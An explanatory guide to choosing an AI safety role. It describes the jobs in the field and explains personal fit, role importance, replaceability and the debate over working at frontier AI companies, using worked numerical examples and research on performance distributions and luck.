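# Personal fit and comparative advantage in choosing an AI safety role

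## What kinds of work does AI safety need, and what does "fit" mean?

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, and it includes politics and administration as well as science. People do this work at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at universities, in governments, and at small nonprofits funded mostly by grants. The field is young and has grown fast. An estimated 300 or so people worked on its technical side in 2022, according to *AI safety technical research*, a career review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their jobs. Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, gave more than $400 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026).

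Newcomers to AI safety have a wide choice of jobs. Career advisers tell them to consider both how much a job matters and their "personal fit", meaning how well they would do it. Judging fit takes some knowledge of what the job involves hour by hour, which many people lack. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* (2026) describes people who rule out whole areas, such as government, without being able to explain what anyone there does.

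### What people in the field do all day

AI safety researchers try to answer questions about how AI systems behave or might come to behave. Empirical researchers run experiments on existing models, while theoretical researchers reason about future systems, often by proving theorems. In *What is it like doing AI safety work*, Scott Emmons, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gave an example of a typical day. He reads papers first thing in the morning, when he concentrates best, then meets with collaborators, handles email, attends the weekly lab meeting, programs for a few hours and does some administration. Nearly all of this research requires a quantitative background. Research leads, who propose projects and set their direction, depend heavily on research taste, the ability to pick questions and approaches that turn out to be worth pursuing. Contributors who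 carry out empirical projects have to be very good programmers.

Many of those contributors are research engineers. They build the software that experiments run on, train and test models, and track down bugs that spoil results. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and described a separate kind of engineering job at the AI companies, which is to put safety measures into products. One of these engineers might have to reduce a model's harmful answers without making it worse at coding or less factually accurate. The companies mostly fill these jobs with experienced engineers they already employ.

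A research manager supports the people doing the research and mostly leaves the science to them. At MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, the manager typically meets each newcomer for half an hour a week, asks how they and the project are doing, helps set goals, comments on drafts and sorts out problems with computing accounts or expenses. *About my Job*, by someone who did this work in London in 2025 after ten years as a product manager in finance, divides 15 imaginary points among the writer's own skills: six for managing people, four for supervising research, three for managing projects and two for life coaching. Colleagues divided theirs very differently. MATS's job advertisement, *Research Manager* (2026), asks for two to five years' experience in some mix of management, mentoring, research and policy, as well as listening skills and empathy.

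Policy specialists spend much of their time explaining technical matters to non-technical people in meetings, memos and briefings. Some lobby legislators or write the internal rules of an AI company. MATS's interviewees thought many technically strong candidates lacked a working knowledge of government, such as which agencies exist and how Congress differs from the executive branch. They also valued the temperament to work with opponents and accept a partial win. The evidence for this description is weaker than for the others, because MATS spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, found almost nothing public about what policy organisations need.

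An operations lead keeps an organisation running by handling contracts, salaries and recruitment and, as the organisation grows, the systems that a team of thirty needs but a team of five doesn't. The job requires orderliness and, in senior posts, experience of managing people. The amount of AI knowledge needed varies. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organisations can usually give finance and legal work to an outsider, but programme and talent management tend to require someone who knows the field.

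Field-builders bring people into AI safety and help them get started. They run university groups, conferences, advice services and fellowships, which are training programmes, usually a few months long, in which newcomers do a supervised project. Some of the work is event planning, including vendors and invitations, according to 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety*. Field-builders also decide what sort of people the field will need in two years, which requires knowing many people and thinking strategically. Their work overlaps a good deal with that of operations staff. People in the field call both "generalists", meaning that they run projects, programmes or organisations rather than specialise in research, and employers find good generalists hard to hire.

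Grantmakers work out which projects should get a donor's money. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) describes his two and a half years at Coefficient Giving. He read and investigated proposals and wrote recommendations for senior staff. He also thought up projects that nobody had proposed and looked for people to lead them. About a third of his time went to other work, such as advising organisations that already had a grant. Hazell thinks the work suits people who prefer breadth to depth and are good judges of character. Speed also helps. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he first looked for the fact that would let him reject a proposal soonest, so that he could spend his time on the stronger ones.

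A founder starts an organisation and at first does a bit of everything, including raising money, hiring and choosing what to work on. Many small research groups grow out of one researcher's idea. The job clearly requires a tolerance for risk, but what else makes a good founder is close to guesswork, because *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found only anecdotes on the subject.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

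Researchers with the same job title can differ greatly. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024) describes three types of researcher, based on interviews that MATS staff held with 31 senior figures in the field in the winter and spring of 2024.

Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiment. Most can run experiments, but they choose which ones to run based on their own theoretical understanding of the problem. The report's examples include Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. Iterators are strong experimentalists who work in quick cycles, using each result to choose the next test. Ethan Perez is the main example. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but excel at managing people and projects, or at communicating.

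Suppose a team suspects that a model behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it. A Connector would ask what different theories of the model's behaviour predict, and look for a single experiment that could distinguish between them. An Iterator would have a first version of an experiment running that afternoon and six variants by the end of the week. An Amplifier would notice that two colleagues were building the same tool, stop the duplication, and later turn the findings into something a civil servant could use.

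The types also develop at different speeds. Iterators have usually proved themselves elsewhere, often as engineers, and can contribute early. Amplifiers learn on the job, as managers in any field do. Connectors take longest because they have to absorb many other people's theories and debate them with busy experts. Inexperienced Connectors tend not to contribute much. In 2024, safety teams at the big AI companies and organisations with fewer than ten staff most wanted Iterators, while organisations with ten to thirty staff most wanted Amplifiers. Small organisations had little need for another Connector, since most had been founded by one and existed to pursue that person's ideas.

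According to yams and colleagues, the scheme is a rough guide to a set of intertwined skills, and experienced researchers are often hard to classify. It summarises what employers said in interviews, so a newcomer who treats it as a personality test will read more into it than the interviews support. The demand figures also go out of date quickly. By late 2025, most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the day-to-day running of experiments.

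### Fit, importance and the other terms

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* (2021) gives the most exact definition of personal fit, which is a person's long-run productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. If the other likely applicants for a swimming teacher's job would, on average, get ten children a term to swim a length, and Ines would get fifteen once she had settled in, her fit for the job is 1.5.

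A person's fit depends heavily on the comparison group. In the 2026 edition of the guide, 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* compares a person with "the typical person in the field" instead. If the weaker swimming teachers have all quit, and those who remain average fifteen children a term, Ines's fit by that measure drops to 1, although nothing about her has changed. The older comparison, with likely applicants, is more useful for someone choosing a job because those applicants are the people who would otherwise do the work.

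Role importance is how much good a typical person in a role does, which 80,000 Hours calls the "average impact" of an option. A typical lifeguard prevents more harm than a typical ticket seller at the same pool, whoever happens to hold the two posts. (80,000 Hours multiplies importance by fit to estimate the good that a particular person would do.)

Absolute advantage means being better at a task than someone else. If Ines would teach more children to swim than her colleague Tom would, she has an absolute advantage over him in teaching. The EA Forum's reference page *Personal fit* points out that personal fit is a measure of absolute advantage. It compares a person with the likely applicants for a role.

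Career capital is whatever puts a person in a better position to do good later. 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* (2026) lists skills, connections, credentials, character and "runway", the length of time a person could live without an income. After a summer teaching swimming at the pool, Ines might have a first-aid certificate, a reference from the manager, a friend on the town council and three months' rent saved. All of it would still be useful even if she never taught swimming again.

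Correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from -1 to 1. Among adults, height has a high positive correlation with shoe size and a correlation of about 0 with the last digit of a phone number. In a structured interview, employers ask set questions and rate the answers against traits the job requires. In the hiring studies that 80,000 Hours relies on, scores from these interviews have a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.07 for years of relevant experience. If interview scores and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.42 means that a candidate who interviews better than average has about a 64% chance of doing better than average at the job, compared with 50% by chance.

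### Where the vocabulary comes from

Most of these terms reached AI safety through 80,000 Hours. In 2011, Benjamin Todd, then a student at Oxford, and Will MacAskill, who was doing a doctorate in philosophy, gave a lecture on which careers do the most good. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why read this guide?*, five of the 30 or so listeners decided to change their plans completely, and Todd and MacAskill founded the organisation soon afterwards. It developed within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. The movement's online forum still keeps reference pages on fit and career capital.

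Most of the ideas behind these terms are older. Absolute and comparative advantage come from the economics of trade. David Ricardo argued in 1817 that a country can gain by importing goods it could make more cheaply itself, and labour economists later applied the same reasoning to people choosing occupations. Career capital resembles "human capital", the labour economists' term for the skills and knowledge that make a worker more productive, but it also includes friends, reputation and savings. The writer Cal Newport also uses the phrase "career capital". *My notes from So Good They Can't Ignore You by Cal Newport*, a reader's summary, gives his argument that people get fulfilling work by first having something rare and valuable to offer in return.

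The correlations come from personnel psychology, the study of how employers select and assess staff. That research mostly follows people in ordinary jobs, and only for a couple of years after hiring, so it is at best a rough guide to who will do well over a decade in a field as new as AI safety.

### Why the choice is hard

Anyone choosing a role has to guess at both fit and importance. Even employers, who know what a job requires and want to fill it well, misjudge fit. 80,000 Hours cites a headhunting firm that placed 20,000 senior people and found that about 40% were gone within 18 months. Importance may be even harder to judge, because AI safety researchers disagree sharply about which technical approaches will work. According to 80,000 Hours, some believe that others' strategies increase the danger.

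The best role for someone also depends on what other people choose. Say a pool needs one lifeguard and one swimming teacher, and Ines is better than Tom at both jobs. Lifeguarding is the more important job and the one she does best. But Tom would guard the pool almost as well as she would, and he cannot teach at all, so the children are better off if Ines teaches. If Tom then takes a job elsewhere and nobody replaces him, she should probably switch to lifeguarding. Ines can ask Tom about his plans, but a newcomer to AI safety seldom knows what the other applicants will choose.

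## How should fit be weighed against the importance of a role?

Career advisers in AI safety usually tell people to multiply the two. 80,000 Hours has recommended some form of multiplication for years, although it has rearranged the rest of the formula several times. 80,000 Hours' *What should you look for in a job?*, an older guide, compares jobs on four factors. Role impact is the opportunity a job gives someone to do good through the work itself, donations or advocacy. Supportive conditions include engaging work, decent colleagues, enough pay and manageable hours. The other two factors are career capital and personal fit, and fit multiplies the rest. The EA Forum has a reference page that describes the standard version, which amounts to:

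(role impact + career capital + supportive conditions) × personal fit

80,000 Hours used to include "exploration value", or what people learn about their options by trying a job. It dropped the term as confusing, but still thinks experimenting is often the most useful thing a person can do. For people who coordinate closely with others, it added relative fit, which compares them with the rest of their community, and community capital, which covers their effect on the community's influence and ability to work together. In 2021, it gave two shorter equations, one multiplying a job's average impact by fit and the other multiplying its average career capital by fit. Its 2026 guide lists all four factors as a sum, then explains that impact and career capital themselves depend on fit, so fit acts as a multiplier. Scoring roles with the sum alone would give fit far too little weight.

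None of these versions has fixed weights. The older guide suggests that people should care more about career capital early in their careers and more about immediate impact late in them. Someone unsure about the long run should prefer skills that are useful in many jobs.

### Why multiply?

Fit is multiplied by the importance of a role because fit is defined as a ratio. If a typical research manager helps ten researchers a year to finish a good project, and Marta would be 1.5 times as productive, she would help 15. Adding 10 and 1.5 would be meaningless, because the first is an amount of good and the second is a ratio.

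People who score jobs out of ten can easily make the mistake of adding the scores for importance and fit. A job with 10 for importance and 0 for fit then gets the same total as a job with 5 for each, even though someone with no ability to do the first job would achieve nothing in it. Multiplying the scores gives 0 and 25, which puts the jobs in the right order. Multiplication also makes a gain in fit worth more in a more important job. Raising fit from 1 to 1.5 adds one unit of good in a job worth 2, and ten units in a job worth 20.

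The argument is weaker for supportive conditions, since being good at a job doesn't shorten the commute, for example. It also requires using the same comparison group for fit and importance. If Marta judges her fit against ordinary applicants but judges the job's importance by its most famous holders, she will overestimate how much good she would do.

### A worked example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a typical person would do 12 units of good in a research post and 10 in a research management post. Marta has offers for both, and her fit is 0.8 for research and 1.5 for management. She would do 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 units of good as a researcher and 10 × 1.5 = 15 as a manager, so she should take the management post, even though the research post is more important. She should prefer research only if a typical person would do more than 18.75 units of good in that post.

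Whichever differs more between two roles, fit or importance, decides which role is better. Marta's two jobs differ in importance by only a fifth, but her fit for management is nearly twice her fit for research, so fit decides. If the research post instead had an importance of 100, ten times that of the management job, she would do 80 units of good there and 15 as a manager, because a twofold difference in fit can't make up for a tenfold difference in importance. In an example from 80,000 Hours, someone would be average in one job and in the top 30% in another, where that group produces twice as much as the average. The second job could then be the better choice even if the first were up to twice as important.

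80,000 Hours advises people to shortlist some high-impact paths and then choose among them mainly by fit. This order makes sense if shortlisted paths differ more in importance from the paths left off the list than from each other. Fit may well vary more than importance within the shortlist, especially in lines of work where the best people achieve several times as much as the average. But too strict a shortlist could exclude a path that falls just short on importance and would still be the best one for somebody exceptional at it. 80,000 Hours accepts that a second-tier job is sometimes the right choice for this reason.

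### What would the next candidate have done?

The figures so far count everything Marta does in the job as her impact, but if she declined, the employer would probably hire someone else. Her counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what would happen if she didn't. Suppose the next candidate for the research post has a fit of 0.75, and the next candidate for the management post has a fit of 0.5.

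| | Research post | Research management post |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by a typical holder | 12 | 10 |
| Marta's fit | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Good done by Marta | 9.6 | 15 |
| Next candidate's fit | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Good done by the next candidate | 9 | 5 |
| Difference Marta makes | 0.6 | 10 |

The subtraction makes management nearly 17 times as good a choice as research, up from about one and a half times. Importance now multiplies the gap between Marta and her replacement, which is tiny for the research post. Even if that post were worth 100, she would make a difference of only 5 there, so a tenfold advantage in importance would no longer be enough to make it the better choice.

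This reasoning is called replaceability. Todd, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, used to illustrate it with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Another surgeon would have saved many of those patients anyway. In its early days 80,000 Hours sometimes went further and suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero. Todd withdrew that claim and apologised for it in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, because he worried that it had put people off valuable jobs. He still thinks that true impact is smaller than it looks, but nobody knows by how much.

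One of his reasons is that the employer may not find anyone else. If the research post would otherwise have a 50% chance of staying empty, the next candidate's expected contribution falls from 9 to 4.5, and the difference Marta makes rises from 0.6 to 5.1. Employers also often report that their first choice is much better than their second, in which case 0.75 is too high.

The rejected candidate's next job also matters. If he takes another safety job that would have stayed empty, and does 6 units of good there, Marta's decision to accept the research post leads to 6.6 units of good in total. If he displaces somebody else, the chain continues until someone fills an empty post or leaves the field. In a field with equally important posts, where everyone who loses out moves down to the next one, Marta's arrival pushes out the person who only just got in, whose fit might be 0.3. The field then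 gains the difference between the good Marta does and the good that person would have done. Comparing Marta only with the runner-up would miss most of this gain.

Economists treat the same problem as one of supply and demand. When one more person wants to do a job, pay falls slightly, employers hire a little more and some other workers drop out. In the textbook model, the number of people employed rises by the elasticity of demand divided by the sum of the elasticities of demand and supply. (An elasticity is the percentage change in the number of workers employers want, or the number of people who want the work, when pay changes by 1%.) If the two elasticities are equal, each newcomer adds half a worker. A newcomer adds close to nobody at a fellowship with 20 funded places, and close to one worker at an organisation that would hire every good applicant. O'Keeffe-O'Dononvan (2014), in *What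 does economics tell us about replaceability?*, found that the number added varies a good deal between industries, depending partly on regulation.

Small errors in estimates matter much more when one estimate is subtracted from another. If the next researcher's fit were 0.6, Marta would make a difference of 2.4, four times the figure in the table. If it were 0.85, she would do slight harm by accepting. Todd suggests asking the employer what it would do without you. If you can't, he recommends relying on questions with more reliable answers, such as whether the organisation does important work and whether you fit the post well, since people who fit well tend to be hard to replace.

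The idea can also do damage when people apply it to themselves. *Replaceability v contextualized worthiness*, an EA Forum post by someone who works with clients in effective altruism, attributes much of the movement's impostor syndrome and indecision to it. Some of these clients wondered for years whether someone better should have the job they already held. This is one practitioner's impression of people who had sought help, so it can't show how common the problem is. But winning a competitive job is some evidence that a person is better than the runner-up, and people who doubt themselves in this way overlook that evidence.

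### How far should anyone trust an estimate of importance?

Numbers like the 12 and the 10 in Marta's example are estimates that people base on arguments about how AI will develop, the opinions of those they respect, and guesses about what an organisation will achieve. These estimates contain a lot of error, so anyone who picks the job with the highest one will tend to pick a job they have overestimated.

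If ten roles are all worth exactly 10, and Marta's estimates of them contain random errors with a standard deviation of 3, the highest of her ten estimates will be about 14.6 on average. That role will look outstanding to her only because it is the one she overestimated most. The more roles she compares, the larger that overestimate is likely to be.

The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average. The older guide by 80,000 Hours recommends this approach for every factor in its framework. Start from the base rate, meaning how things usually turn out in similar cases, and move away from it only as far as the strength of the evidence allows. In the simplest model:

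best guess = average + reliability × (estimate − average)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between jobs. Suppose the jobs on Marta's list average 10 and she puts one of them at 30. If half the variation in her estimates is error, her best guess for that job should be 20.

The same correction shrinks ratios. If reliability, now measured on a logarithmic scale, is one half, an apparent tenfold difference in importance becomes a difference of about 3.2 times. If reliability is one quarter, the difference becomes about 1.8 times, and a well-established twofold advantage in fit would outweigh it. The advice to let importance dominate when roles differ tenfold therefore applies only when the difference is still that large after the correction. Someone who has read a few blog posts about a research agenda probably can't establish such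 a difference.

How far to lower a high estimate of a role's importance toward the average depends on how much roles actually differ. If some jobs in AI safety matter a hundred times as much as others, a high estimate is more likely to be accurate, and a person who discounted it heavily would miss the best opportunities. The right discount also depends on the evidence. A team leader's account of a specific project that an empty post has delayed for six months is better evidence than a general impression that the team does important work.

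Estimates of fit need the same treatment, since even structured interviews predict performance only loosely. This complicates 80,000 Hours' advice that people who can't decide between several promising jobs should usually choose the one that suits them best. The advice is still reasonable when the jobs are similarly important or estimates of their importance are close to guesswork, partly because good fit also brings career capital and satisfaction, even if the job turns out to be less important than expected.

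### Work inside the frontier companies

Experts disagree about whether some jobs do more good than harm. The main examples are safety jobs at the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, wrote an open letter to researchers there, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that each company must win the race because only it would use the technology responsibly. He concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he describes how he played down the dangers for years so that he could keep doing work he loved, and he asks company researchers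 to consider whether they are doing the same.

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) gives an example of how safety research could make things worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and most researchers regard it as a safety technique. It has made models easier to control but also more useful, which has arguably sped up the whole field and left less time to deal with the larger dangers. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much safety research reduces risk on balance.

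The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued for working inside an AI company when he left the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to help decide how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he estimates at least a 10% chance that companies like Anthropic will build something that destroys humanity's future, and says nobody has an adequate plan for preventing it. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. His decision doesn't depend on that view, because he believes one person's work can be good inside a company that is harmful overall.

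Carlsmith also thinks that companies can do some things better than outsiders, such as setting an example in testing for danger or providing credible evidence of it. Some of these could help to slow AI down. He acknowledges several drawbacks. Anthropic already employs a large share of the field's talent, and must approve anything he publishes about his work there. His shares in the company would give him a financial reason to want it to succeed. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, explains in *Career update* that he decided against starting a nonprofit or taking a university post mainly because he expected to have more effect in the near term at a company that trains large models.

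Joe Benton made the opposite move in 2026, when he left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that the public won't support limits on AI while it can't see what is happening inside the companies, and that outside checks could change this. He describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on.

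These writers mostly agree about the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that when another Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning in September 2026, important staff who were staying endorsed it. The writers disagree about what one more safety researcher changes. Bengio thinks the researcher mostly helps the race along, while Carlsmith thinks the right person in the right post makes the race less dangerous. Nobody has measured this, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Many of the advisers also have something at stake. Bengio is recruiting for LawZero, his own nonprofit, and Carlsmith has accepted company shares. 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

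The colleagues' fear of less conscientious replacements is a replaceability argument, and it works only if the job does good. A careful safety researcher who would be replaced by a careless one has a strong reason to stay. 80,000 Hours considers the argument weak for harmful work. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the runner-up, and doing harmful work better causes more harm. If the importance of a job is −10, a person with a fit of 1.5 does 15 units of harm where a typical person would have done 10. 80,000 Hours adds that the companies pay very well and hire fast, which suggests that they are short of talent and that an extra person increases the total work done.

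One adviser to 80,000 Hours defended even working on making models more capable, as a way to learn. About 6,000 authors attended a leading machine learning conference in 2021, so one more researcher would add only a six-thousandth to the field. That researcher could gain skills and influence worth much more to safety. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people could use it to justify almost anything, but doesn't reject it completely.

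People disagree less about some jobs at AI companies than about others. 80,000 Hours recommends considering jobs in safety research, information security and safety policy design. It advises against most of the rest, including sales, fundraising and general operations, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leadership. It guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is useful however responsible the company is, but that the value of a communications job depends heavily on the company. People can also use what they learned at a company after they leave. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the example of Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute.

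Someone who can't settle the question can still include both possibilities in the calculation. Suppose Marta thinks there is a 60% chance that a company safety post is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −8. Its expected importance is 2.8, and with a fit of 1.5 she should expect to do 4.2 units of good. An outside post worth 5, at a fit of 1, would be slightly better. If she raised the 60% to 75%, the company post would be much better, at 8.25. Her fit increases both the good and the harm she might do, so she can't decide whether to take the job just by knowing she would excel at it. She also has to form a view on the disagreement between Bengio and Carlsmith, and watch for evidence that would change it.

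### Should anyone take an important job they would do badly?

80,000 Hours says it would never recommend taking a high-impact job that you would be bad at. Its own formula doesn't support a rule that strict. If a job is worth 100 and Marta's fit is 0.3, she would do 30 units of good, twice as much as in the management post. The 2021 version made the more cautious claim that a person with very low fit could end up with very little total impact, however important the job.

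The rule looks better when other candidates are considered. If the next candidate for that job has a fit of 0.6, Marta would reduce the good done by 30 units by accepting, and the loss would be greater if the job were more important. Employers do sometimes choose the weaker candidate. An applicant who has good reason to think the interviewers overrated her, and who knows of a stronger candidate, should probably withdraw.

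Uncertainty about a job's importance strengthens the rule further. Few jobs that look ten times as important as the alternatives really are. If this one is worth 20, Marta would do only 6 units of good in it. She would also leave with weaker references and fewer skills than she could gain elsewhere. In some jobs a poor performer does harm, which a positive fit score can't represent.

The clearest exception is a useful role that would otherwise stay empty. If a small research group can't find anyone to do its accounts, a slow, unskilled bookkeeper is better than none, as long as someone checks the work. Beginners may also wrongly conclude that they're bad at a job, because fit refers to long-run productivity. A researcher who struggles for six months and then does better than the typical applicant for ten years was a good fit from the start.

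## How much more do the best people achieve, and can it be foreseen?

Fit matters more in jobs where people's results differ widely, and in some jobs a few people achieve much of what gets done. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when a few cases account for a large share of the total. Wealth is heavy-tailed, but height isn't. Daniel and Todd's research review, *How much does performance differ between people?*, illustrates the difference with strangers walking into a room one by one. Each new tallest person will probably be a centimetre or two taller than the previous one, but the first billionaire to arrive may well be richer than everyone else in the room combined.

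### The dispute over the bell curve

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued against a long-held assumption among psychologists who study work: that performance follows a bell curve, with most people near the average and very few far from it. Some psychologists had enforced the assumption by telling supervisors to spread their ratings around the middle, or by dropping unusually successful salespeople from the data. O'Boyle and Aguinis collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and checked whether each sample fitted a bell curve better or a power law, under which extreme results are far more common. For their largest study, they counted the articles that 490,185 researchers had published in the top five journals of 54 academic fields over nine and a half years. The power law fitted better in all 54 fields.

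Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that the choice of measures had created much of the skew. They set out seven conditions that a measure of job performance should meet. For example, it should cover the full range of performers, compare people in similar jobs over a fixed period, and reflect what workers do. When they used measures that met more of the conditions, a bell curve usually fitted better.

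The journal study left out every researcher who had published nothing in the top journals, and excluding low performers can make performance look more skewed than it is. For example, someone who measured only men taller than 1.9 metres would find most of them just over that height and a few well above it, and might wrongly conclude that men's heights are heavily skewed.

The two sides also measured different things. Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Cumulative Advantage* that their critics defined performance as how people do their work, while they themselves counted results, such as sales or publications. The critics had already accepted that the results were very far from a bell curve. Someone who wants to reduce the risks of AI should care mainly about results, but results depend on other people's choices as well as the worker's own.

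Aguinis and colleagues explain much of the inequality by cumulative advantage, in which early success brings further opportunities. In American football, a receiver who catches well gets more passes, so he catches more balls even if his skill never improves. A safety researcher whose first paper goes well may similarly attract better collaborators and more funding. Across 229 datasets, the researchers found heavier tails in jobs where people had more autonomy and where past success made further output easier, and lighter tails where the job limited output. By these criteria, results should be more unequal in research than in a job like payroll administration.

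Later work from the same group weakened the original claim about power laws. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017), Joo, Aguinis and Bradley compared how well seven kinds of distribution fit the 229 samples. In 75% of the samples, the most likely fit was a distribution with an exponential tail, which has fewer extreme cases than a pure power law. They think this pattern arises when some people steadily add output faster than others. If so, someone's rate of output so far predicts their future output better than how well they started.

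Daniel and Todd give this debate little weight. They doubt the statistics on both sides. For example, they note that Beck and colleagues tested the bell curve only against an exponential distribution, which isn't heavy-tailed. They also think it's obvious that how unequal performance looks depends on the job and on what people measure.

### How much do the top 1% produce?

Daniel and Todd think it is more useful to ask what share of the total comes from the top 1% of people. If everyone contributed equally, that share would be 1%.

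| What they measured | Among whom | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Company value | Start-ups funded by Y Combinator | Over 80% |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list | Authors with at least six weeks on it | 46% |
| Income | Everyone in the world, 2005 | 21% |
| Citations over a career | Scientists with long careers | 7.2% |
| Papers over a career | Scientists with long careers | 4.0% |
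| Output | Applicants for jobs such as cook | 3.7% |
| Output | Applicants for jobs such as mail carrier | 3.0% |

The last two figures are probably about twice as high as they should be. In another of Daniel and Todd's tables, a cook at the 99th percentile produces only 1.7 times as much as the median cook, so the top 1% can hardly produce 3.7 times the average. If output followed a bell curve with the spread they report, the top 1% of cooks would produce about 1.8% of all cooks' output, and the top 1% of mail carriers about 1.5% of all mail carriers' output. Daniel and Todd warn that they didn't check their spreadsheets very thoroughly. With the correction, the gap between science and simpler jobs is wider than in their table.

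Some of the other figures are also uncertain. Two standard computer programs, given the same bestseller data, estimated the top 1% of authors' share at 46% and 71%. The groups also aren't comparable, because the scientists had all published at least ten papers over at least 20 years, which leaves out everyone who gave up early. Still, the differences between groups are too large for these problems to explain. Scientists' results are clearly more unequal than cooks' and much less unequal than start-ups'. Quoting start-up figures to a would-be safety researcher therefore probably exaggerates how much the best researchers achieve.

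### Why small advantages can add up to large ones

Daniel and Todd cite William Shockley's 1957 suggestion that science has a heavy tail because a researcher's abilities multiply each other. To publish a paper, a scientist has to think of a good problem, work on it effectively, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write it up and respond well to criticism, among other things. If these abilities multiply, a failure at one step can cancel out strength at the others, as when a brilliant experimenter publishes nothing because they never finish a draft.

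If output is the product of five abilities, someone who is 20% better than a typical colleague at each of them will produce about 2.5 times as much (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2). If output were the sum of the abilities, the same person would produce 20% more.

The effect is similar when every step of a project has to succeed. If there are ten steps, someone with a 90% chance of getting each one right will finish the project 35% of the time, while someone with a 95% chance will finish it 60% of the time. Economists call this O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

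But multiplication doesn't guarantee a very heavy tail, because few people are better at everything. Suppose about one person in six is at least 20% better than the median at any given ability. If the five abilities are unrelated, only about one person in 10,000 will be that good at all five, and the top 1% of people will produce about 2.8% of the output. If the abilities always go together, the top 1% will produce 7.9%, slightly more than the figure for scientists' citations. (Both calculations assume that each ability is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve.) People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, so the true share is probably somewhere in between.

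Abilities may not multiply. In the psychological studies that Daniel and Todd mention, models that add traits such as intelligence and conscientiousness have generally fitted job performance better than models that multiply them. But most of those studies concern ordinary jobs, where a single weakness is unlikely to reduce someone's output to zero.

### How much of a track record is luck?

A scientist with several famous papers may be unusually able or unusually lucky. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate the two by studying the careers of 2,887 physicists. They found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any of the papers that he or she had written. Scientists tend to have their greatest success when they are young mainly because they write more papers then. Yet some physicists' papers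 consistently attracted more citations than others'. Sinatra and colleagues explained both findings with what they call the Q-model:

citations to a paper = Q × p

In the model, Q is specific to each scientist and stays the same throughout their career. The other factor, p, is luck, which varies randomly from paper to paper but has the same distribution for every scientist. To estimate Q, researchers average the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts and subtract the average logarithm of luck in the field. Using logarithms keeps one highly cited paper from dominating the estimate.

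*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the same method to films, books and music. Christopher Nolan, who has directed many popular films, has a Q of 1,719. Michael Curtiz, whose only outstandingly popular film was *Casablanca*, has a Q of 4.8.

In physics, luck varies much more from paper to paper than Q does from person to person. According to Daniel and Todd, a paper at the 99th percentile of luck gets 9.4 times as many citations as the same scientist's median paper, while a scientist at the 99th percentile of Q gets 2.9 times as many citations per paper as the median scientist. These figures imply that luck accounts for about four-fifths of the variance in the logarithm of a single paper's citations.

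Over a long career, much of the luck averages out. If someone has written n papers, the reliability of their average as a guide to Q is:

reliability = variance of log Q ÷ (variance of log Q + variance of log p ÷ n)

With the spreads for physicists, reliability is 18% after one paper, 40% after three and 82% after 20. The success or failure of a newcomer's first AI safety paper is therefore little evidence of whether their Q is high or low.

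Luck may matter less in other fields. Using data on 1.2 million scientists, Janosov and colleagues put luck's share of the variance between 52% in theoretical computer science and 56% in astronomy. The physicists in the earlier study had all stayed in their field for at least 20 years, which may have made them more alike in Q.

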